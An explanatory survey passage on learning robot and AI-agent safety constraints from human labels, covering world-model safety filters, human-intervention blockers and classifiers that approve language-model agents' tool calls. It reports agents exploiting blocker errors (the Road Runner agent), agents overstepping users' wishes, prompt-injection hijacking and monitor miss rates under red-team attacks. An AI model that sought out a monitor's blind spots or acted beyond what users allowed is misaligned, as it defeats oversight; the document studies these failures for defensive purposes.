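Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in this setting. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always follows its policy on the first input can have an infinite expected loss. But if all the inputs are very unfamiliar, even a cautious agent has no safe way to find out where its policy works, and no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall will shrink towards zero. Their algorithm follows the policy only on fairly familiar inputs, and stops following it where the results show harm. Its guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so it is of little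 use for camera images.

A simulator can also take the labeller's place. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control*, object that SABRE and similar methods need true safety labels and a safety rule with a known structure. Their algorithm, SAVMPC, simulates each proposed action and searches for a sequence of actions that would bring the robot back to where it was. If the search succeeds, the robot may take the action. Otherwise the algorithm tries another action, and after too many failures it ends the episode.

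This works if the robot can never leave an unsafe state, because any state with a way back to a safe state must then be safe too. In the corridor, the simulated robot would fall from cell 7 to the stairs and be unable to get back up, so SAVMPC would reject the action without asking the owner.

Pflueger and Everett compared SAVMPC's results with the correct ones in 300,000 simulated trajectories of up to ten steps among obstacles. The search counts as successful if the robot gets within a set distance of its earlier state. SAVMPC made 264,064 errors with a distance of 0.075 and 27,974 with 0.15, all false alarms. However, a larger distance makes a missed danger more likely, because the robot may get close to its earlier state without being able to return to it.

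The method also depends on harm being irreversible and on the simulator detecting that it is. If the simulation doesn't track the state of the cat, SAVMPC will let the robot run the cat over.

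## Labelling imagined states instead of visited ones

SABRE's robot needed five queries to find the top of the stairs because it could ask only about cells it had observed. With labels in cells 2 and 9, seven threshold rules remain, with $k$ from 3 to 9. A robot that may ask about any cell can start in the middle. It asks whether "forward" is safe in cell 5 and learns that it is, which leaves $k$ = 6 to 9. "Forward" in cell 7 is unsafe, which leaves $k$ = 6 or 7, and a query about cell 6 decides between them. The robot needs at most three queries wherever the danger begins.

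Asking ahead also provides labels for places the robot can't safely reach. This matters if someone later switches the robot on in another part of the house, beside a hazard it never came near during training.

The robot has no picture of such places to show the owner, but a world model can generate one. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what the robot will observe after each action. Given a real picture from cell 7 and the action "forward", it generates the next picture and can continue for many steps. The owner can label the generated pictures while the robot stands still.

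### How ReQueST chooses its questions

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation). It works as follows:

1. Record the agent acting in the training environment, without a labeller, and train a model of where episodes start and what each action does.
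2. Use the model to generate trajectories.
3. Ask the labeller to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train an ensemble, which is a group of neural networks that all learn from the same labels.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the labeller is satisfied with the ensemble's predictions.
6. Let the agent act in the real environment. It plans by trying out sequences of actions in the model and choosing the one with the highest predicted reward.

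Reddy and colleagues used random actions in step 1, so the agent may enter unsafe states. They argue that many later tasks can share the same model, so the agent need not repeat the random actions for each one. They also suggest using safe demonstrations or recordings of past failures instead.

ReQueST has no separate safety rule. It predicts the reward for a step from $s$ to $s'$ as

$$\hat R(s,a,s')=\sum_{c} p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c,$$

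where $p$ is the ensemble's average probability for each label $c$, and $R_c$ is a fixed value for that label. In one experiment these values were 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe. A step that must be either good or unsafe then scores higher than a neutral one if its chance of being unsafe is below one in eleven. In a car-racing experiment the values were 10, 0 and −1, to keep the car from becoming too cautious, and the chance could be almost ten in eleven. As with the can-collecting robot, the designer's numbers determine how much danger the agent will accept.

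Random trajectories would waste many queries on level floor. ReQueST instead adjusts a trajectory $\tau$ step by step to maximise

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau).$$

The acquisition function $J$ estimates how useful the labels would be, and $p(\tau)$ is the probability that the model gives to the trajectory. Each round generates one trajectory for each of four aims:

- High uncertainty, measured by how far the networks' predictions diverge from their average. If two of four networks give a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and the other two give it 10%, the divergence is 0.37. If all four give it 50%, the divergence is zero.
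- High predicted reward. These trajectories show what the agent would try to do if it started work now, so the labeller can correct anything that the networks wrongly rate as good.
- Low predicted reward. These show what the networks rate as most dangerous. An agent that pursues reward seldom produces such examples, so the training data would otherwise contain few of them.
- Novelty, measured by distance from the trajectories already labelled. This helps most at the start, when the networks' disagreement is still a poor guide.

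Choosing queries by uncertainty alone would miss errors that all the networks share. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the networks first learned from demonstrations that moved up and to the right towards a goal, and they predicted high rewards beyond the goal as well. Searching for high predicted reward therefore produced queries in the far corner of the map, and the labeller marked those steps as neutral. In the racing game, dropping the low-reward queries did the most harm, because the car rarely left the road unless ReQueST searched for ways to make it leave.

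The constant $\lambda$ controls how realistic the queries are. When $\lambda = 0$, ReQueST may generate a jump that no action could produce, or a picture as meaningless to the labeller as the composed characters in the experiment Settles describes. At the other extreme, each step must be the one the model predicts. The racing game needed this strict setting, and Reddy and colleagues also had to start each clip from a real picture, because the clips were otherwise incomprehensible. The navigation task needed $\lambda = 0$.

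### From a simple map to human contractors

The navigation task has a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The agent starts in the goal's corner during training and in the trap's corner afterwards. With simulated labellers, ReQueST recognised all the unsafe states and its agent never entered the trap. The baseline agents could ask only about states they had visited in training. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and 75% of their runs failed.

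Reddy and colleagues programmed the rules of movement by hand and let a query jump to any point on the map, so the test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is getting a learned model to depict the trap. The result shows how much an agent can gain from labels on unvisited states, but it isn't evidence that a model can generate those states. The agent also gained only when it started the test in a different corner from the one it had trained in. When the corner was the same, ReQueST did no better than the baselines and sometimes did worse.

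In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with a learned video model and human labellers. The agent had to collect up to three apples in a simulated arena with no walls, where it could fall off the edge. Twenty contractors, told not to fall, spent 160 person-hours exploring the arena and produced about 15,000 recordings for the video model. Labelling took another 10 person-hours. Contractors watched generated clips and drew a curve for each that was high near an apple and dropped to the minimum when the agent came too close to the edge.

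ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case before it learned to stay on. All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes the contractors made while exploring. The finished ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, while the standard agent ate all three.

A second version of the arena replaced the edge with two blocks whose distance apart set the reward signal. The standard agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples, while ReQueST's agent still did the task. The world model placed the blocks at random if they weren't visible in the first picture, so Rahtz and colleagues always started the agent facing into the arena from a suitable spot. In the model's clips of the arena without walls, apples sometimes flickered in and out of view, and its long clips could turn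 into a jumble of colours.

In principle, a designer could run the finished agent inside the world model to check that it is safe. Rahtz and colleagues found their models too inaccurate for this, and chose the reward network's settings by running agents in the actual arena. As they acknowledge, a designer couldn't choose settings this way where a fall would be a real accident.

### Letting a person drive inside the model

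ReQueST's search for useful trajectories is slow. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, July 2026) compares ReQueST with DROS, a simpler method in which a person plays the racing game inside the world model. The player can deliberately drive on to the grass, and the labeller then marks steps from these drives as good, unsafe or neutral, as in ReQueST.

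ReQueST took more than three minutes to generate each clip of 50 steps, so a labeller would have waited about 242 minutes for the 75 clips used for its best result. The DROS player needed five minutes to record ten drives. DROS also earned a higher return, although with ten trials per method the evidence for a real difference was weak ($p = 0.06$). The two methods did not differ in how often the car went on to the grass. DROS's clips were more varied, probably because a person who understands the game knows which situations are worth trying.

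To reduce driving on grass, Kazantzidis and colleagues changed the labeller's task. Their DROPJ method shows the labeller two clips and asks whether each is safe. If only one is safe, the reward model is trained to prefer it with a target probability of 1. If both are safe, the labeller picks the better one, and the target is 0.75. Safety therefore influences the learned reward more than speed does. DROPJ's car kept off the grass significantly better than DROS's and slowed down for bends.

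Labellers still had trouble with the generated clips. When two people judged the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, partly because the model had generated things that made no sense.

Kazantzidis and colleagues call all these methods completely safe during training because the agent never acts in the real game until it has finished learning. That claim does not cover collecting the world model's data. A person drove 600 episodes in the real game, mostly safely but sometimes off the road on purpose, so the data included the hazard before the labeller was asked about it.

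### Working back from labelled failures

A world model can also make delayed harm easier to handle. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use labels only for failures already visible, such as sweets that have spilled from a bag. They then use the model to compute which earlier states make the spill unavoidable.

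The world model compresses each observation into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns from labelled pictures to give negative values to failures and positive values to everything else. Leaving out randomness and discounting, the method then calculates

$$V(z)=\min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z'_a)\Big\},$$

where $z'_a$ is the latent state that the model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is negative if the robot has already failed or if every available action leads to failure.

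The floor in cell 7 is polished, so the robot slides onto the stairs whatever it does. Let $\ell$ be 1 in cells 0 to 7 and −1 on the stairs. Every action in cell 7 leads to a value of −1, so $V$ is −1 there too, even though the owner would call the cell safe. In cell 6 the robot can still stay where it is, so $V$ is 1. A safety filter can therefore stop the robot in cell 6 by replacing "forward" with the highest-value action.

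Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter reduced safety failures by 63.6% compared with an imitation-learned policy running without it. They add that, in theory, even a perfect solution gives an assurance only with respect to the data used to build the world model and the classifier. *AnySafe* (2025) trains the filter with many different images as possible constraints, so a user can change the forbidden set by supplying an image, without training a new filter.

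A classifier that reads $z$ can use only the information in $z$. Suppose the world model leaves a thin cable out of $z$ because the cable hardly affects the next picture. The floor then has the same latent state with or without the cable, and the classifier must either miss the danger or raise a false alarm. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure this problem by grouping similar latent states and actions and computing the overlap, which is the share of safe examples whose group also contains an unsafe one. If 30 of 200 safe examples are in such groups, the overlap is 15%, and a filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least 15% of the safe examples to stop all the recorded hazards.

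Mootz and colleagues compared three ways to use the labels in a visual navigation task: training a classifier on top of a finished world model, adding the labels to the world model's own training, and training a separate encoder on the labels alone. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap. When all three filters were calibrated to the same limit on missed dangers, its filter also refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Such an encoder can recover a cable that the world model left out, but not one that was never in the camera's view.

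### Hazards the model has never seen

Suppose all of the corridor robot's recordings end in cell 7. In each of them "forward" led to more level floor, so the world model may well generate more level floor beyond cell 7. The owner correctly labels that picture safe. None of ReQueST's four aims corrects this error when the queries must follow the model, because the model never generates the stairs. The robot is now worse off than if it had not asked, because it has a wrong "safe" label for going forward from cell 7, which, as before, certifies the fall as safe.

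World models make this kind of error. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained one on data from a simulated car that had never entered a forbidden region. When they had the model predict a drive into the region, the car in the generated images jumped to a safe place.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, found a similar bias with a real robot arm. They adapted an existing video model using only successful attempts to pick up and place a cup, then altered the actions and ran them on the arm to see which ones failed. For 65 of 71 failures, the model's prediction was closer to a picture of success than to one of failure. After further training that included executed failures, the model made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 failures kept out of training, compared with 27 after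 further training on successes alone.

The automatic measure somewhat exaggerates the problem. When three people looked at predictions for 15 of the failures, they judged 8 to be successes before the repair and none after it, while the measure counted 13 and 6. Even so, a labeller who relied on the original model's clips would have approved about half the failures. (These were failures at the task, such as releasing the cup too early, and need not be dangerous.)

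The model has to learn from failures what a different action would have changed. In simulation, Xu and colleagues compared training on 140 failures made by altering successful attempts with training on 140 that arose when a policy did the task. The gap between the predicted values of successful and failed actions was 0.124 with the altered attempts and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. The test cases were also altered attempts, which favoured the first kind of training data. *WorldGuide* (2026) trains on both kinds of failure, from deliberate disturbances and from partly trained policies, so that its model doesn't predict success for actions that fail.

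Adding failures can also make a model undervalue some successes. On one set of simulated tasks, the repair by Xu and colleagues cut the share of failures that the model gave a high value from 80% to 30%, but the share of successes that it gave a low value rose from 31% to 38%. A model can also give failures low values without being able to tell them from successes. On another set of tasks, both before and after the repair, the model gave a high value to only 2.5% of failures but a low value to about 99% of successes, so a robot that relied on it there would refuse almost everything.

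However, the model in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) generated realistic failures after being fine-tuned only on successful demonstrations. In these failures, the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact. These are small departures from the motions the model was trained on, much smaller than a fall down a staircase would be.

Rahtz and colleagues tested the premise more directly. They removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model, collected new labels on its clips, and found no significant change in safety. This is encouraging for hazards that are visible from a safe distance. The safe recordings still showed the edge of the arena, and the contractors gave the lowest score to any approach to it, so the model never had to generate a fall. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies to some extent on such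 near-unsafe states. By contrast, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, with no near-unsafe state to label.

#### Treating the unfamiliar as dangerous

A designer can instead make the robot avoid actions whose results the model can't predict reliably. Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and treat large differences between their predictions as a failure, in addition to the failures people have labelled. If the robot has never gone forward from cell 7, the predictions for that action should differ widely, and the filter will block it.

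In a simple driving task, this worked with 1,000 safe trajectories and no examples of failure. The filter separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 94%, which is the average of its accuracies on the two groups. A harder task required a robot arm to pull the middle block out of a stack without dropping the top one:

| Safety filter | Runs that failed | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|
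| None | 41% | 1% |
| Labelled failures only | 30% | 1% |
| Disagreement only, trained on successes | 28% | 1% |
| Labelled failures and disagreement | 20% | 8% |

Disagreement alone prevented about a third of the failures, roughly as many as labelled failures did. With both kinds of information, one run in five still failed. Seo and colleagues conclude that data from successes alone is not enough in complex settings, and they warn that the model's predictions may be wrong even in familiar situations.

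The safest way to give the model examples of a hazard is to stage them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers, or having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The owner of the cleaning robot could put a thick mattress on the stairs and let the robot drive over the edge a few times, so that the model could learn what "forward" does in cell 7. But she can stage only the hazards she has already thought of.

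## Trained classifiers that take over from the labeller

Most of what the robot's camera sees will be unlabelled, however many hazards the owner stages, and the robot still has to act. The test for certified policies keeps every safety rule that fits the labels and treats an action as unsettled where those rules disagree. A designer who trains a neural network usually keeps only the one rule that training happened to produce. That rule classifies every picture, including pictures unlike any the owner has labelled.

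### One rule in place of all the rules that fit

Suppose the owner has labelled "forward" safe in cell 6 and unsafe in cell 9. As before, this leaves cells 7 and 8 in dispute, so a certified policy stops in cell 7. A small network trained on the same two labels might fit an S-shaped curve between them, with these probabilities that going forward is unsafe:

| Cell | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
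| Danger score | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

The robot needs a yes or a no, so the designer picks a threshold and blocks any action that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot goes forward from cell 7 and falls. With 0.2, it stops in cell 7 and collects the pile of dirt. With 0.04, it stops in cell 6 and doesn't collect the pile. Any threshold between 0.05 and 0.27 works in this example.

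Without a label in cell 7, though, the designer can't know that. Another network could fit the two labels equally well and give cell 7 a score of 0.02. The threshold would then have to be so low that the robot might hardly move. The designer also can't tell from a score alone whether it comes from a label. The score of 0.05 in cell 6 does, but the network could give the same score to a picture of the cellar steps, which nobody has labelled.

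Designers accept this because a network can take camera images as input, and nobody has a practical way to compute the set of all large networks that fit a set of labels. A wrong label also does less damage to a network, because it shifts the curve a little, whereas it can permanently remove the true rule from a version space.

### What the agent does instead

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) put a program between the agent and the environment, much like the layer that Bennett and colleagues later used to enforce certified policies. To "prune" an action, the program withholds it from the environment, shows the agent the same state again and gives it a large negative reward. In the paper's example, an agent that tries to step into a lava pit stays on its square and loses at least 200 points. The agent receives no sign that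 a person intervened, so it can't distinguish the intervention from the environment's own response.

In a small world, the program can store every pruned state-action pair in a table, and the person can stop watching once the agent has tried each catastrophic action once. Camera images hardly ever repeat exactly, so Abel and colleagues propose training a classifier on the person's decisions instead. The classifier would replace the person once it passes a test on decisions held out from training.

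A designer can also prune by estimated value. Suppose the estimates $Q_H(s,a)$ are all within $\beta$ of the true values, and the program prunes every action whose estimate is more than $2\beta$ below the best estimate in that state. The best action is never pruned, because its estimate is at most $\beta$ too low and any other action's is at most $\beta$ too high. An action that isn't pruned can be at most $4\beta$ worse than the best one, because the rule allows a gap of $2\beta$ between their estimates and each estimate can be off by $\beta$. If the estimates are accurate to within one point, the program prunes a fall that loses 1,000 points but may permit one that loses 3.

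Abel and colleagues state that the agent's whole policy loses at most $4\beta$, but their proof covers only a single action. If the agent loses up to $4\beta$ at every step, its total loss can reach $4\beta/(1-\gamma)$, or $40\beta$ with a discount factor of 0.9. The guarantee also covers only reward, so it does not protect a possession that the owner values but the reward function leaves out.

They tested pruning on *Catcher*, a simplified version of the video game *Pong*, with a program that blocked any action that would push the paddle over a speed limit. An agent without this protection gradually learned to keep to the limit, and after 400,000 actions it performed nearly as well as the protected one. But its total return over that period was about five times worse because of the mistakes it made while learning.

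Holding the agent in place works in a grid where nothing changes until the agent moves. A car at speed keeps moving when its controller sends nothing, so a blocked action has to be replaced with a real one. Saunders and colleagues used a different replacement in each of their three Atari games. In *Pong* it was always "up". In *Space Invaders* it was the agent's own action without the shot. In *Road Runner* the agent had to choose again. The action with the lowest danger score was always allowed so that the agent never ran out of options, which means that a dangerous action gets through when every action is dangerous.

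### Four and a half hours of blocking

Saunders and colleagues call their scheme HIRL, for human intervention reinforcement learning. One of two researchers on the team watched every frame of a slowed-down game for four and a half hours. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher blocked the action and the agent received a penalty. The researcher's decisions became the training data for the "Blocker", an image classifier that then took over from the researcher for 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at normal speed.

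Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to forbid: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in *Pong*, shooting the agent's own barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*. The agent could avoid all of these at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. Harm that becomes unavoidable some time before it happens, as with the polished floor in cell 7, would have been much harder to block.

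Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With the Blocker, agents caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. The *Pong* Blocker also worked on agents it had not been trained with, even one that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

A comparison agent that was penalized but not blocked never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, the researchers counted how often the protected *Pong* agent still attempted a catastrophic action after mastering the game. It did so about once every 80 episodes (0.012 per episode). The rate dropped to zero only when they switched off learning and made the agent always take its most probable action. This suggests catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites an earlier lesson. The agent's probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept drifting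 between one in a billion and 0.3. The Blocker therefore has to stay on permanently, even if the agent appears to have learned to be safe.

Results were worse in *Road Runner*. Dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second, so dying could raise its score. An early version of the Blocker kept deaths rare for a long time, but after 16 million frames the agent found a position at the top of the screen where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

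The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames. With a Blocker retrained on the corrected labels, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or about one death every 10,000 frames. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005. The experiment was done in 2017 with a network that was tiny even then, so the error rate is only of historical interest. The agent's discovery of the error is more instructive, because better classifiers also make some errors.

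### Why a good score on held-out labels is not enough

Before a classifier takes over from the labeller, it can be trained on some of the labels and tested on the rest. If it catches nearly all the dangers in the test, it will catch nearly all of them in use, provided that the cases in use come from the same source as the test cases. That assumption is reasonable for a machine that sorts letters by postcode, because people don't change how they write addresses in response to the machine.

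Abel and colleagues warn that the distribution of states and actions shifts as the agent learns, so this assumption fails and the usual statistical guarantees don't apply. Blocking can also shift the distribution. In *Space Invaders* the agent starts on the left, and when the person stopped it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it had never received a penalty. The researchers estimated that they would have had to label for 70 hours to collect enough examples from under the other two barriers, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right. Otherwise, almost all the held-out labels would have come from the left of the screen, and a Blocker that was useless elsewhere could have passed the test.

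The other problem is that an agent that pursues reward learns to repeat the classifier errors that earn it reward. Suppose there are a thousand equally common kinds of dangerous action and the classifier misses one of them, so its miss rate on held-out labels is 0.1%. The agent loses 50 points whenever the classifier blocks it and gains 5 when a dangerous action gets through. Over time it stops attempting the 999 kinds that bring a penalty and repeats the one that brings a reward, perhaps in every episode. The classifier hasn't changed, but it now misses nearly all the dangerous actions that the agent attempts. Saunders and colleagues similarly describe the *Road Runner* agent as searching randomly for images that the Blocker gets wrong.

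A good score is still some evidence that a classifier will work. The *Pong* Blocker still worked against an agent that favoured the forbidden zone, probably because "the paddle is too low" is a simple enough rule for a network to learn across all states. A good score is weakest as evidence where hazards are varied and the agent can gain from the classifier's mistakes.

Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes, so that the labels cover the new behaviour. This corrects errors once someone has seen them, but to prevent the first accident, the person has to return before the new behaviour starts. Dangerous attempts also become rarer as the agent improves, so each new example takes longer to find (a later section covers this).

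A cautious threshold helps with doubtful cases, such as cell 7 with its score of 0.27. It doesn't help with a hazard that scores 0.001, because a threshold low enough to block that would block almost everything. The errors left for the agent to find are therefore hazards that the classifier scores as almost certainly safe.

The designer could instead train several networks and block an action if any of them classifies it as dangerous. If three networks each miss 10% of dangers and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.1%. But the networks can share an error, as Bennett and colleagues warned, and the agent's search leads to the states where all three are wrong. The system could also call the person back when the networks disagree. Saunders and colleagues point out that any system that decides when to call must itself miss no dangers, so for every new kind of catastrophe it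 has to either block the action or make sure that the person is watching.

### Constraints inside a language model

Accuracy and protection can come apart even without an agent that learns from its mistakes. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on the internal workings of language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model represents the text so far as a list of a few thousand numbers. The method, called SaP for "safety polytope", uses a small extra layer to turn this list into features $\tilde f$, and counts the text as safe only if

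$$\phi_k^\top \tilde f \le \xi_k \quad\text{for every } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

Each constraint compares a weighted sum of the features with a limit, which defines a flat boundary. The safe region inside all the boundaries is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon with no dents. Each example is labelled only "safe" or "unsafe". Training pushes each safe example inside every boundary and each unsafe example outside at least one. Bennett and colleagues also used weighted sums in their experiment, but they kept every set of weights that fitted the labels, whereas SaP keeps one.

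If the text leaves the region, SaP looks for the smallest change to the language model's internal numbers that brings it back in, and the model continues from there. This is another way to replace a blocked action. The researchers tested SaP with nine kinds of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. They compared it with an ordinary neural network of the same size, trained on the same labels and used for the same kind of correction.

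| Language model | Harmful replies without SaP | With SaP | Held-out accuracy, SaP | Held-out accuracy, ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 91.2% | 97.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 84.0% | 87.6% |

The ordinary network was more accurate on held-out labels for all three models, yet it gave less protection. A likely reason is that the correction produces internal states that no labelled text produced, so accuracy on held-out labels doesn't measure how well the classifier handles those states.

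SaP's corrected replies were sometimes incoherent, especially from Ministral-8B, which may account for part of that model's improvement. SaP also has no rigorous guarantee, because the known limits on how many labels it takes to learn a polytope depend on assumptions that are hard to check. The best number of boundaries seems to depend on the setting. In SaP's tests, protection improved up to 20 or 30 boundaries, but *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), a follow-up on whether flat boundaries are the right shape, found that two were enough in its own tests.

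### When the action is a tool call

Language models are increasingly used as agents that can delete files, send emails or click buttons by issuing commands known as tool calls. The action is the proposed tool call, and the state is the context, which consists of the user's instructions and everything the agent has done and read so far. The same command to delete a folder may be what the user wanted or a disaster, depending on the context.

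For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators explored 193 websites and labelled 4,939 actions as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and three reviewers then checked the labels. Adding an item to a shopping cart is low-risk, for example, and deleting an account is high-risk. The annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, so many labels are based on consequences they predicted but didn't observe.

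A model with seven billion parameters, trained on 1,982 of these actions, detected 83% of the high-risk actions on websites from its training data and 90% on new websites of familiar kinds. It detected 67% on social and entertainment sites, which the researchers had left out of training. It also wrongly flagged harmless steps towards a risky action, such as filling in a passport application without submitting it. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% too low for high-stakes use, because it would miss one risky action in twenty.

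In their design, the user decides whether to approve, reject or revise a flagged action. Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, build this choice into the classifier, which tells the agent to execute an action, ask the user or refuse. They object that a simple "unsafe" label covers both harmful actions and harmless ones that the user might not want. If $p_E$ and $p_A$ are the classifier's probabilities for "execute" and "ask", the agent executes the action when

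$$\frac{p_E}{p_E+p_A}\ge\tau,$$

and otherwise asks. If "refuse" is the most probable answer, the agent refuses whatever the threshold $\tau$ is. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "execute", 0.3 for "ask" and 0.1 for "refuse". The ratio is 0.67, so the agent goes ahead if $\tau$ is 0.5 and asks if it is 0.78. The best balance between the two kinds of error came at 0.38 for a customer-support program, 0.50 for a database and 0.78 for a password manager.

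At the best overall threshold, the classifier asked the user about 5% of the actions it should have executed and executed 5% of those it should have asked about. On an email service left out of training, these rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. The shift to a new service thus mostly led to more unnecessary questions, whereas in *WebGuard* it reduced safety.

The training data for Safety Sentry also include short descriptions of users, because a cautious user may want to be asked about an action when an easygoing user does not. The researchers tested pairs of cases in which adding a description changed the right answer. Safety Sentry was right in 88% of cases without the description and 87% with it, while Claude Opus 4.7, a general-purpose model, dropped from 72.5% to 56.5%. Without the description, the same action in the same context can have two correct labels, and collecting more labels won't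 settle which one the classifier should learn.

#### How far labellers agree

Two language models labelled the 9,203 steps in the Safety Sentry data. The researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set, where the labels reached 92% agreement with people. *AgentDoG* (2026), which also trains a classifier for agents, takes a majority vote of four language models and passes ties to people. Voting makes it feasible to label thousands of long records, but any error that most of the models share directly enters the training data.

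People don't always agree with each other either. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people independently judged each of 160 complete runs and gave the same verdict on 80% of them. A classifier that copied one person perfectly would therefore match the other on only 80% of runs. Even where both people agreed, the language model judge's verdict differed from theirs 15% of the time. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports 85% agreement between two experts on a representative sample of phone-use actions, with a third category for actions that failed.

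Saunders and colleagues suggested asking labellers to explain why an action is catastrophic, hoping to learn more from each label. Their explanations may be less consistent than their verdicts. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students classified 50 unsafe runs. Their classifications matched the final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and the harm it could do, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had gone wrong.

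### Classifiers that approve commands

Classifiers now make millions of such judgements without a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of the requests and tended to stop reading them. In auto mode, a classifier, itself a language model, decides whether to allow actions that aren't on a list of routine ones. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because these might persuade it to make a bad decision.

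The classifier works in two stages. The first decides quickly and errs on the side of blocking, and the second reasons more carefully about whatever the first flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With both stages, false alarms fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The second stage cleared about 95% of the false alarms but also let through about 11% of the real cases that the first had caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

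Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the classifier will stop about eight dangerous ones, miss two and block 40 harmless ones. After a false alarm, the agent usually needs only one more attempt, because it receives the refusal along with an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. This also limits how long an agent can keep trying variations, which the *Road Runner* agent could do for millions of frames.

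The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Other tests gave very different results. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. The whole system missed 81% of dangerous actions, counting those that never reached the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two more tests from later in the year.

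| Dangerous actions in the test | Missed |
|---|---|
| Real cases from Anthropic staff | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Deliberately ambiguous tasks, actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% |
| Dangerous commands also shown to paid testers | 11% |
| Artificial attacks by an outside firm, after improvements | 7% |

Anthropic improved the classifier during the year, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the first three tests were run at about the same time. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and the 17% to the different workload. A miss rate depends on both the classifier and the cases it is tested on, so someone whose instructions are often vague should expect a miss rate above 17%.

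The last row of the table came from a further round of labelling and repair. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found attacks that got past the classifier, and Anthropic used them to improve it. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, it caught about half of what it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of what it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. This is better evidence than a repeat of the original test would have been, because the improvement carried over to new cases.

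OpenAI has a similar system for its programming agent, Codex, which normally works in a restricted area of the computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside that area. In the paper's illustration of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. In artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes and 99.3% of attempts to hijack the agent through instructions planted in material it reads.

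The researchers used artificial cases because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few of the rare, dangerous ones. They keep the reviewer separate because training an agent to finish its tasks pushes it to treat the need for approval as another obstacle, which is what the Blocker became for the *Road Runner* agent. Repeated refusals therefore end the run. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide firm guarantees.

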